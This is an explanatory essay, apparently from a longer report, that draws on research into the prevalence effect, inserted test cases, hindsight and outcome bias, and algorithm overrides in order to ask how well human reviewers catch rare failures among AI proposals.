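Psychologists disagree about why people who learn from experience underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar (2006) argued that the cause is sampling error, because people who have seen only a few cases have usually seen fewer rare events than the odds would suggest. For example, if 1,000 reviewers each approve 100 proposals with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about 905 of them will see no failures, and the other 95 will see a failure rate of at least 1%, ten times the true rate or more. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience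 Based Decisions*, reply that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error can explain.

Telling reviewers the true failure rate would correct for sampling error, but it may not solve the whole problem, because people seem to drift away from odds they already know. When they choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they tend to prefer the sure loss at first, then switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. Showing the failure rate next to each decision would probably work better than mentioning it once in training.

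### Missing what rarely appears

Reviewers also have to notice the flaw when a bad proposal arrives. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

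Rarity also appears to affect experts doing their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session.

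| | Normal work (about 1% cancer) | Laboratory (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. Seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. The laboratory readers also knew they were in a study, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved.

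The problem may be worse at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which is lower than in most of these experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. How often each kind appears seems to matter, so a reviewer who sees many missing tests may still overlook a rare security hole.

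*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not clearly change. The shift may be overestimated, because smaller studies found larger effects, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished.

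Some of this reluctance is sensible. The more cautious reviewer in the earlier example caught 70% of the bad proposals instead of 40%, but rejected 20% of the sound ones instead of 5.3%. When 5% of proposals were bad, this meant rejecting about nine more sound proposals for each extra bad one caught. If only 1 in 1,000 is bad, the number rises to about 490. Extra suspicion is then worthwhile only if a failure is hundreds of times as bad as losing a sound proposal, or if the reviewer can ask for a second check that takes little effort instead of rejecting.

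### Feedback can make it worse

Telling reviewers how each approval turned out may make them miss more failures. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every decision than in those that gave none, although the 95% interval was wide (0.08 to 1.86). When targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect no target.

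Summaries given after a block of trials had no clear effect on the shift. This might be a reason to prefer monthly reports to constant updates, but all six estimates for summaries came from a single publication.

Experiments that directly varied feedback suggest the same. Caruso and colleagues cite tests with road hazards and cancerous blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback. Without feedback, the opposite can happen in some tasks. In an experiment by Levari and colleagues, people who saw fewer and fewer blue dots among purple ones began to call more of the purplish dots blue. Reviewers who rarely see a serious flaw and never learn the outcomes might similarly start to reject proposals for trivial flaws.

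The effect of feedback can also last. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected judgements from 803 people, many of them medical students, on whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each block had 80 pictures, and either 20% or 50% were melanomas. After a block with feedback, people were more reluctant to report a melanoma in the next block if 20% of the pictures had been melanomas, and more willing if 50% had been. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next one. People's ability to tell melanomas from moles changed little.

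None of these experiments involved AI proposals, and reading a software change is quite different from looking at a mole. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the task being visual. A reviewer who gets 999 reports of success and one of failure correctly learns that almost all proposals are fine, and so may read the next one less carefully.

### Short bursts of failures

If frequent targets with feedback make people more willing to report a target, an organisation could deliberately provide such targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 to counter the prevalence effect, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

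*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback. Only 2% of the images contained a target. Ten times during the search, people were given a burst of 40 extra images, half of which contained a target, and got feedback on their answers. They then missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. Overall, they had moved their cut-off for reporting a target but were no better at telling which images contained one.

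Two later studies were more encouraging. Chen and Howe report that bursts improved discrimination as well as detection among airport baggage screeners and laboratory staff who check cervical samples for cancer. In the baggage study, the improvement lasted when weapons became rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

We don't know how often people would need a burst. Chen and Howe say that the effect wears off within a few dozen trials. Wolfe's skin experiment found no fading over the next block of 80 pictures, even when that block came a day or more later. Neither result shows whether a burst on Monday would still help on Friday, after hundreds of ordinary proposals.

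A reviewer's burst could consist of 40 old proposals, half of which failed, with the result shown after each judgement. This could also teach reviewers what the failures looked like, which might improve their ability to tell failures from sound proposals. Without that improvement, reviewers would stop about 490 sound proposals for each failure they stopped.

### Inserted test cases

Many countries already insert test cases into airport screening. Threat Image Projection adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately if they have spotted it. Anthropic also used an inserted test case when it planted the dangerous command in testers' coding sessions.

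Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted test cases help people find real targets. Students searched for a letter T among similar Ls, and 10% of the ordinary displays contained one. Scattering 50 test displays, all with a T, among 250 ordinary ones improved detection in the ordinary displays about as much as showing the test displays in a single burst.

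The improvement did not carry over to a different target. In a second experiment, students looked for both T and O. When every test display contained the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but not the other. In a third, which tracked eye movements, people looked first at shapes resembling the letter that had appeared more often in the test displays. Similarly, Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes 16 volunteers who got better at spotting knives in luggage with training but did not keep that improvement when the knives changed size.

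So test cases with missing error checks will probably not help reviewers find leaked passwords, and the most dangerous failures may be of a kind nobody thought to insert. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* suggests another approach for threats that are hard to predict. Novices in the study learnt to recognise 14 categories of permitted items instead of weapons, and could then search simulated baggage effectively. Reviewers might likewise study what sound proposals normally look like and question anything that looks different.

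Becker and colleagues suspect that discrimination improved in their test, because detection rose without more false alarms. But false alarms were too rare to be sure. In their fourth experiment, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. If people had only moved their cut-off, false alarms would have risen from 1.0% to about 1.5%, an increase that would be easy to miss.

Chen and Howe looked for a gain in discrimination and found no convincing evidence of one. They compared two ways of using the same amount of screeners' time. In one, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and screeners used the time saved to search extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. In an experiment with simulated tumours, the extra images increased both detection and false alarms, and discrimination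 stayed about the same. Chen and Howe therefore advise against a clinical trial. Because they compared the extra images with a second reader, their result doesn't show that test cases are useless where only one person reviews each proposal.

Test cases might also help by keeping people alert. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the prevalence effect mainly to drifting attention. Baggage screeners have said that the fictitious weapons make their work more engaging, and research cited by Becker and colleagues found that detection rose at airports that adopted the system.

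### Test cases as a measurement

The argument for inserting test cases is stronger when the aim is to measure reviewers. Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of bad proposals and another misses 15%. If they receive similar work, the first reviewer's approvals will fail about twice as often, but showing this would take about 23,500 real approvals from each reviewer. By the same formula, about 120 test cases per reviewer would be enough, which would take a year at ten a month.

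Test cases work only if they are about as hard to spot as real failures. The safest source is past proposals that failed, lightly disguised. The organisation also has to make sure an approved test case never takes effect. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names and numbers and kept the readings out of official records.

Measurement and training call for different numbers of test cases. Evans and colleagues wanted to see how radiologists normally performed, so they added test cases slowly enough that cancer would still seem rare. Becker and colleagues found that test cases improve detection mainly by making targets seem more common, so reviewers who saw enough of them to be trained would no longer be performing as they ordinarily do. Feedback on the test displays was not essential, but Becker and colleagues still recommend it because people otherwise never learn about the targets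 they missed.

The distortion of the base rate is therefore the main way the method works, and it can spoil a reviewer's stated probabilities. Suppose an organisation adds ten bad test cases to every 1,000 real proposals, one of which would fail. The reviewer now sees 11 bad proposals for every 999 sound ones, so the odds of failure are 11 times as high as in the real work. If the reviewer has fully adjusted to this, the organisation can correct for it:

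real odds = stated odds ÷ 11

The correction changes a stated risk of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 1% (odds of 1 to 99). With a threshold of 2.4%, the recommendation would be rejected at the stated risk and approved at the corrected one. The correction removes the effect of general suspicion but keeps any real gain in the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

Reviewers may adjust only partly, even when they are told the true rate. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations affect a search differently depending on whether people formed them from experience or from instructions. The organisation can measure the remaining distortion by comparing ratings of real proposals before and after it introduced the test cases.

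### Pooling records across reviewers

Combining all the reviewers' records also gives them more failures to learn from. If 20 reviewers each approve 1,000 proposals and one in 1,000 fails, most of them will see one failure or none, but together they will have about 20. With 20 failures, the 95% interval for the overall rate runs from about 0.6 to 1.5 in 1,000. A reviewer with a clean record can then see that the risk isn't zero, and everyone can study what the 20 failures had in common.

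Pooling doesn't show which reviewers are good. It can, however, stop an organisation from reading too much into one person's luck. A simple method is to add the same imaginary average record to each reviewer's own, such as five failures in 5,000 approvals:

estimated rate = (failures + 5) / (approvals + 5,000)

A reviewer with no failures in 1,000 approvals then gets an estimated rate of 0.8 failures per 1,000, and a reviewer with two failures gets 1.2. Adding a record of 5,000 approvals is right if reviewers' true failure rates typically differ from the average by about 45%. If they differ less, the added record should be larger.

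Failures pooled across reviewers are real, so the main doubt is whether a lesson from one reviewer's work applies to another's. Failures in accounting software may teach little to someone who reviews website designs. A reviewer who receives a detailed account of 20 failures every month could also easily come to think that failures are common, so each account should include the number of approvals.

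Pooling also depends on routine administrative work. GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, examined six years of results from the fictitious weapons at American airports. The data were incomplete every year, partly because software was incompatible and results were not uploaded automatically. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the screening, had not done a national analysis even of the results it had.

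The TSA also runs covert tests in which people try to carry forbidden items through checkpoints. GAO reports that the pass rates in one of these programmes were probably higher than screeners' real performance. In separate tests in 2015, undercover investigators got through in 67 of 70 attempts, according to The Washington Times (2017). Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, so they don't show whether practice on fictitious weapons carries over to real ones. Comparing the same screeners' results on fictitious weapons and in covert tests would be a good way to find out, but it requires complete records.

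### Near misses and lesser faults

For every proposal that causes serious damage, there may be many near misses, such as faults that an automatic test catches before they do harm. If 2% of one reviewer's approvals lead to a near miss and 4% of another's do, about 1,140 approvals from each reviewer would be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 1 and 2 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 approvals from each.

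Near misses help only if their causes are similar to those of failures. A reviewer could halve the number of formatting errors without preventing any loss of data. Chen and Howe report that in the 2007 experiments, people found a rare tool more often when another tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle in 44% of the images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* attributes improved detection only to the bursts, so even the benefit from similar targets is uncertain.

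Twenty pooled failures are too few to rank reviewers, but they are enough for an organisation to check whether its failures and near misses have the same causes. Suppose 10% of approvals change the payment system, but 40% of near misses happen there. If failures have the same causes as near misses, about eight of the 20 should involve the payment system, compared with two if failures are spread evenly across approvals. Five or more would be likely if the causes are the same (95%) and unlikely if failures are spread evenly (4%).

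Near misses can also distort reviewers' estimates of the base rate. If there are 20 near misses for every failure and the organisation logs both as "incidents", reviewers may start rating the risk of failure at 2% instead of 0.1%. It would be clearer to ask reviewers for two probabilities, one for any fault and one for serious damage, and to score them separately. The first would give reviewers frequent feedback, and the organisation could compare the second with the pooled record.

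## How does knowing the outcome distort the review of past approvals?

When an approved proposal causes damage, someone usually later asks whether the reviewer should have stopped it. This evaluator may be a manager, a colleague or the original reviewer, and already knows that the proposal failed. That knowledge can cause two biases. Hindsight bias makes the result seem more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias makes the decision seem worse because it turned out badly, even to an evaluator who knows exactly what the risk was at the time.

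Suppose a reviewer correctly estimated a software change's risk of failure at 2% and approved it because that was below the organisation's 2.4% threshold. The change then fails. An evaluator with hindsight bias thinks the reviewer should have seen a higher risk, while one with outcome bias accepts the 2% estimate but still calls the approval a mistake.

### Failures look obvious afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), students in Israel read short accounts of events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students' accounts included a final sentence that gave one of the four as the true outcome. Students who weren't told the outcome put a British victory at 34% on average, and those told that the British had won put it at 57%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, people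 rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by 11 percentage points on average.

Reporting an ending about doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was larger for endings that had seemed improbable. If the odds also double at lower risks than Fischhoff tested, an evaluator who would have said 2% beforehand will say about 4% after a failure. With a threshold of 2.4%, a correct approval would then look wrong.

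The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. An evaluator who knows which line of code caused a crash may likewise find that line glaring, and forget that a dozen other odd lines in the same change did no harm.

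In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. In a third, participants overestimated what other people had known. An evaluator is likely to make the same mistake about a reviewer.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. The successful one had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Hindsight bias has featured in more than 800 papers, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on one experiment, but the average effect in research up to 1991 was small (a correlation of 0.17).

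Even a small bias could matter to reviewers who study their own records. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes hindsight bias as people failing to notice how much an event has changed their view of the world, which leads them to underestimate how much they have to learn. A reviewer who feels they half expected a failure has less reason to change how they read the next proposal.

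### Good decisions with bad results

To isolate outcome bias, Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, told people the risk. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in the other the man died. Twenty students rated the quality of thinking behind this and similar decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct):

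| Decision | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chooses liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chooses liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Physician orders a worthless test | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Physician picks one of two equally good tests (result: disease A) | −0.07 | −1.30 |
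| Physician picks one of two equally good tests (result: disease B) | −0.22 | −1.35 |

Each student rated both versions of every case, and many said they had remembered their first answer and repeated it, so the table may understate the bias. Of the eight students Baron and Hershey questioned afterwards, seven said outcomes should not count but still rated the successes higher. Four of the eight wrongly believed they had ignored the outcome.

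Medical cases leave room for doubt about what the physician knew, so another experiment used gambles decided by a roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated choosing an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200 at 7.5 when the gamble won and −6.5 when it lost. Ratings also depended on the outcome of the rejected option. Taking the certain $200 scored 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. So an organisation that carries out a random share of its rejected proposals may start to blame reviewers for sensible rejections when the proposals succeed.

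Outcome bias can also affect whom people trust. In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card was red. In one version, the classmate first tried a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. Switching makes more sense after a loss, because a black card is a reason to avoid the unknown deck. But after two losses, 12 students became less willing to let the classmate decide again and three became more willing. After two wins, 13 became more willing and one became less willing. A manager could easily make the same mistake by giving the riskiest proposals to whichever reviewer has been lucky.

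Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a larger gap than in the original study. They rated the patient's decision 1.76 after a success and 0.90 after a death. Only 44 participants said the outcome should not count, but they too rated successes higher (1.71 compared with 0.96). Most of the others apparently saw nothing wrong with judging a decision by its result, although some may have thought the question was about possible outcomes.

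### Experts judging other professionals

Professional knowledge doesn't remove the effect. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where patients had come to harm. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or the reverse. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The anaesthesiologists may have thought the danger was easier to foresee when the injury was permanent, or they may have judged the care more harshly, so the experiment doesn't separate hindsight bias from outcome bias.

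van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, found a similar effect among 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in the Netherlands. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovered or turned out to have the clot. Across six such cases, the trainees' average mark was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not, and the pass mark was 6.

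The supervisors also made about 31% more criticisms after a bad outcome. Nearly all of their comments (97%) were about the trainee's reasoning rather than the result, so an organisation can't detect outcome bias by checking whether a post-mortem focuses on reasoning. Van Sassen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zwaan and colleagues in which doctors found twice as many errors in identical reasoning when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong. Some of the supposed causes that reviewers find in a failed approval may be just as common in approvals that worked.

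It isn't clear which of the two marks was fairer. The trainee overlooked the second diagnosis in both versions, so the supervisors may have been too generous when the patient recovered. An organisation that reacts only to results will miss careless approvals that happened to succeed.

Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, compared 41 patient-safety experts with healthcare staff and members of the public. Everyone read about three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. When the patient died instead of suffering little or no harm, people held the staff more responsible (3.25 compared with 2.99 out of 5). The share recommending punishment also rose, from 25% to 34% among the public and from 15% to 24% among the experts. Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces outcome bias without eliminating it. But support for punishment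 rose as much among the experts as among the public, although the experts' increase was only from six people to ten.

However, people did not rate the incidents as more avoidable when the patient died. This is some evidence against hindsight bias as the explanation, but they rated all the incidents as highly avoidable, which left little room for an increase.

### When a bad outcome is fair evidence

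Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew, if the evaluator doesn't already have that information. They therefore told their participants everything relevant that the physician had known.

Suppose careful approvals fail 1% of the time and careless ones 6%, and an evaluator can't tell how carefully a reviewer read a particular proposal. If half of all approvals are careless, a failure raises the probability of carelessness from 50% to 86%, so the evaluator has good reason to consider it. But if only 5% of approvals are careless, a failure raises the probability to just 24%, and most failures follow careful approvals.

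Hershey and Baron (1992) criticised other studies of judgement by outcomes for failing to establish that it was a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their criticism relied on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of inferring A from B because A leads to B. The example suggests that both sides are partly right. Failure is evidence of carelessness, but how much it should change the evaluator's mind depends on how common carelessness is.

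The argument for using outcomes is strongest when the reviewer had information that the evaluator can't recover, or has a motive to misreport it. It weakens as the record improves, because an evaluator who can see the proposal, the stated risk and the reasons can judge most of the decision directly. The log may still not show how carefully the reviewer read the proposal, so it would help to record how long the reviewer had it open.

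Outcomes are also fair evidence about a series of similar decisions. Twenty failures among the 130 proposals rated at 10% are a reason to suspect that those ratings were too low, though any single failure is almost no evidence of that.

### Looking only at the failures

Even an unbiased evaluator who looks only at failures will reach the wrong conclusions. Organisations are likely to do this because bad results prompt investigations. In the study by Lea and colleagues, participants rated the importance of investigating at 4.09 out of 5 when there was little or no harm and 4.73 when the patient died.

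Consider the reviewer with 930 approvals, 30 of which failed. Of the failures, ten had a stated risk of 2% and 20 had a stated risk of 10%. Here are the reviewer's Brier scores, where lower is better, next to those of two people who give every proposal the same risk:

| | The 30 failures only | All 930 approvals |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's ratings | 0.86 | 0.029 |
| 50% for everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
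| 100% for everything | 0 | 0.97 |

If we score only the failures, the reviewer looks much worse than someone who says 50% every time. Lerch and colleagues (2017) call this the forecaster's dilemma. When people check forecasts only after an extreme event, skilful forecasters look worse than those who always raise the alarm.

A post-mortem can even get the direction of the error wrong. The reviewer gave 800 proposals a 2% chance of failure, so we would expect 16 failures, but only ten occurred. The reviewer was slightly too pessimistic about this group, yet a post-mortem that looked only at the ten failures would suggest overconfidence. If the reviewer responded by rating everything at 50%, they would reject all 800 proposals, although the group was well worth approving. The new policy would then look very successful because there would be no failures to investigate.

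The search for causes goes wrong in the same way. Suppose the evaluator notices that 24 of the 30 failed proposals (80%) had very short descriptions, and concludes that short descriptions are a warning sign. If 720 of the 900 successful proposals (also 80%) had short descriptions, description length doesn't help a reviewer predict which proposals will fail.

### Accountable for results or for reasoning

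People can be made to answer for how their decisions turned out (outcome accountability) or to explain how they reached them (process accountability). If a reviewer has to answer for every failure but not for rejecting good proposals, the safest course is to reject anything doubtful. Process accountability looks fairer, and Lerner and Tetlock (1999), among others, report that it can improve judgement, while outcome accountability tends to have harmful side effects.

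The benefit of holding people accountable for their process depends on the task. De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that when a task involved weighing several pieces of information, people who had to justify their process were more accurate than people accountable for outcomes. They found no difference on a task that people probably solve by remembering similar cases. Reviewers may both weigh information and remember similar cases, for example when a change reminds them of one that failed last month.

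Other experiments found no gain in accuracy. In one pair, 254 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary insects were from features such as leg length. Everyone saw the right answer after each of 250 practice judgements. Some also had to explain 20 of their judgements well enough for another person to reproduce them. Explaining did not make them more accurate, whether the features combined by simple addition or in a more complicated way, and people who gave better explanations were no more accurate than those who gave worse ones. The people who had to explain their judgements did become slightly less confident just after doing so.

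Perhaps process accountability doesn't help much, and looks good in other studies because outcome accountability does harm. But everyone in the insect experiments earned money for accurate answers, so even the comparison group had some responsibility for results. Explaining 20 of 250 judgements may also have been too little to change how people worked.

Process accountability can also have drawbacks. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that it led people to use irrelevant information more often. It did not improve overall accuracy, although calibration improved in one experiment and discrimination in the other. An organisation therefore shouldn't expect written justifications to make its reviewers much better at spotting bad proposals. The justifications are still useful to an evaluator, who would otherwise have to guess what the reviewer was thinking.

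### Which safeguards work?

Warning evaluators about these biases is the easiest safeguard, but it doesn't seem to work. Van Sassen and colleagues say that earlier research found such warnings ineffective. In their own experiment, supervisors marked each trainee, wrote down strengths and weaknesses, and then marked the trainee again. The gap between marks given after good and bad outcomes stayed the same, so reflecting after learning the outcome did not help either.

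An outcome record already provides a second safeguard, because the reviewer states a probability before anyone knows the result. An evaluator who later remembers a 2% estimate as 10% can check the record. But the evaluator can still decide that 2% was an unreasonable estimate, and the record doesn't prevent outcome bias either. Baron and Hershey's participants knew about the 8% risk and still thought worse of the decision when the patient died.

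Recording the reviewer's reasons as well may help more. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues (2016), who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to decision-makers' intentions before they evaluated the decisions. This suggests showing evaluators the reviewer's reasons before they judge the approval, though a short note in a log may not have the same effect.

The most reliable protection is to have evaluators judge the decision before they learn the result. PSNet, a patient-safety website run by a US government agency, recommends this for classifying diagnostic mistakes, and notes that radiologists interpret chest X-rays differently when they know what happened to the patient. Fischhoff's experiment supports the idea indirectly, because the students who did not know the ending could not be influenced by it. However, none of these experiments tested blind review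 as a routine in an organisation.

Van Sassen and colleagues consider withholding outcomes impractical in everyday medicine. They also think it undesirable, because bad outcomes prompted supervisors to give more criticism, most of which was specific enough to learn from. Hiding the outcome is easier with a log of AI proposals, and the evaluator can still learn it after writing down a judgement. A notorious failure will be hard to disguise, so it would be better to ask someone from another team to evaluate that approval.

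Blind review also requires including successes, because an evaluator who is given only failures knows each outcome without being told. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, a review written for surgeons, recommends discussing good results as well as complications and asking whether the team got them right for the right reasons. The paper doesn't report an experiment testing this advice, but the case for including successes is mostly arithmetic, as the Brier scores show.

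To avoid rereading all 900 successes, the organisation could mix the 30 failures with 90 successes chosen at random, and ask an evaluator to estimate the risk of each proposal from what the reviewer could see at the time. The ratio of failures to successes is ten times higher in this sample than in the real approvals, so the organisation would need to divide the evaluator's stated odds of failure by ten. Ratings made among inserted test cases need the same kind of correction.

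The ranking is more informative than the estimates. If the evaluator rates some failures as much riskier than the successes, the reviewer probably missed something visible, and the organisation can show them what it was. If the evaluator rates the failures as no riskier than the successes, the organisation probably couldn't have expected the reviewer to spot them.

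## Do professionals with years of outcomes overrule algorithms well?

Judges, sales planners, recruiters and child-welfare workers have been overruling statistical recommendations for years, and databases hold the results of many of their decisions. Many of these professionals are not good at spotting bad recommendations. That doesn't necessarily mean people can't learn to do so from outcomes, because it is often doubtful whether they ever saw the results of their decisions.

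### When experience should produce skill

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein studied the skilled intuition of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an experienced person's intuition. The work has to contain regular clues to what will happen, and the person needs long practice with prompt and clear feedback. A reviewer can't learn to spot which software changes will fail if nothing visible at the time of approval predicts it. Even when there are clues, the reviewer may never connect them to failures that surface two years later.

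In 2015, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer distinguished "kind" learning environments, where the cases people learn from match the cases they later judge, from "wicked" ones, where they don't match, for example because some outcomes are missing. A log of approvals is wicked, since the reviewer learns only from proposals that looked good enough to approve but has to judge every proposal.

Both accounts are about what the person sees. A recruiter can't learn from hires who quit within weeks if the resignations are recorded only in another department's database, so that recruiter's bad decisions wouldn't show whether feedback works.

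### Overrides that made things worse

The most detailed evidence comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of the recommendations to release, 54% of the recommendations to detain, and 18% of all recommendations.

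A judge may overrule the algorithm just because they are willing to accept more risk, without disagreeing about which defendants are riskiest. To separate leniency from discrimination (the ability to tell higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones), Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of them commit misconduct. If only 11 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's choice of whom to release led to two extra cases.

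The court assigned cases almost at random, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate the missing results for detained defendants with a version of the earlier comparison between strict and lenient reviewers. Without using the random assignment, they could say only that between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10%, or about six judges, did better. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random. These shares are imprecise. The 95% interval for the share who did worse than random release runs from about 42% to 97%, and the share who beat the algorithm could be as high as about 22%.

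If the judges had released everybody, an estimated 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct, compared with 15.9% of those they did release. That difference could be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the judges detained riskier people than they released.

The judges do not seem to have been pursuing some other goal. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or the estimated cost of each offence to society. The less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness either, since the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

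Recruiters also seem to overrule good advice too often. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) covers 15 firms that hired people for similar low-skilled service jobs and introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. With the test in place, 445 recruiters made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants. They could make exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. On average, they made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

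Hoffman and colleagues judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed, because turnover was costly for these firms. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires' stays were about 6% shorter. The test itself lengthened stays by about 25%, but the gain was less than half as large at locations with an exception rate one standard deviation above average.

This could be unfair to recruiters who had weak green applicants, so Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a recruiter passed over one month but who were hired there later. If the recruiter had seen something special in a red applicant, that person should have stayed longer than the better-rated applicants who were passed over. But the passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer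 than the yellows, which could be chance. The test is slightly unfair to the recruiters, because the passed-over applicants who were eventually hired may have been better than those who never were.

The recruiters may also have made exceptions to hire workers who would leave sooner but produce more. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and it was no higher under recruiters who made more exceptions. The data also don't include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after all the greens had declined would look like an exception. The main result held when the analysis included only cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. Hoffman and colleagues did not estimate what share of recruiters did better than the test.

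Doctors may have similar trouble. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and others, which found that differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat.

### Overrides that helped

Sales planners have a better record. In many companies, a computer forecasts demand for each product, and planners adjust the forecast for unusual events they expect, such as a promotion. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the actual results from four companies. Sales figures arrive whether or not the planner changes the forecast, so it is easy to see whether the computer's forecast or the planner's was closer.

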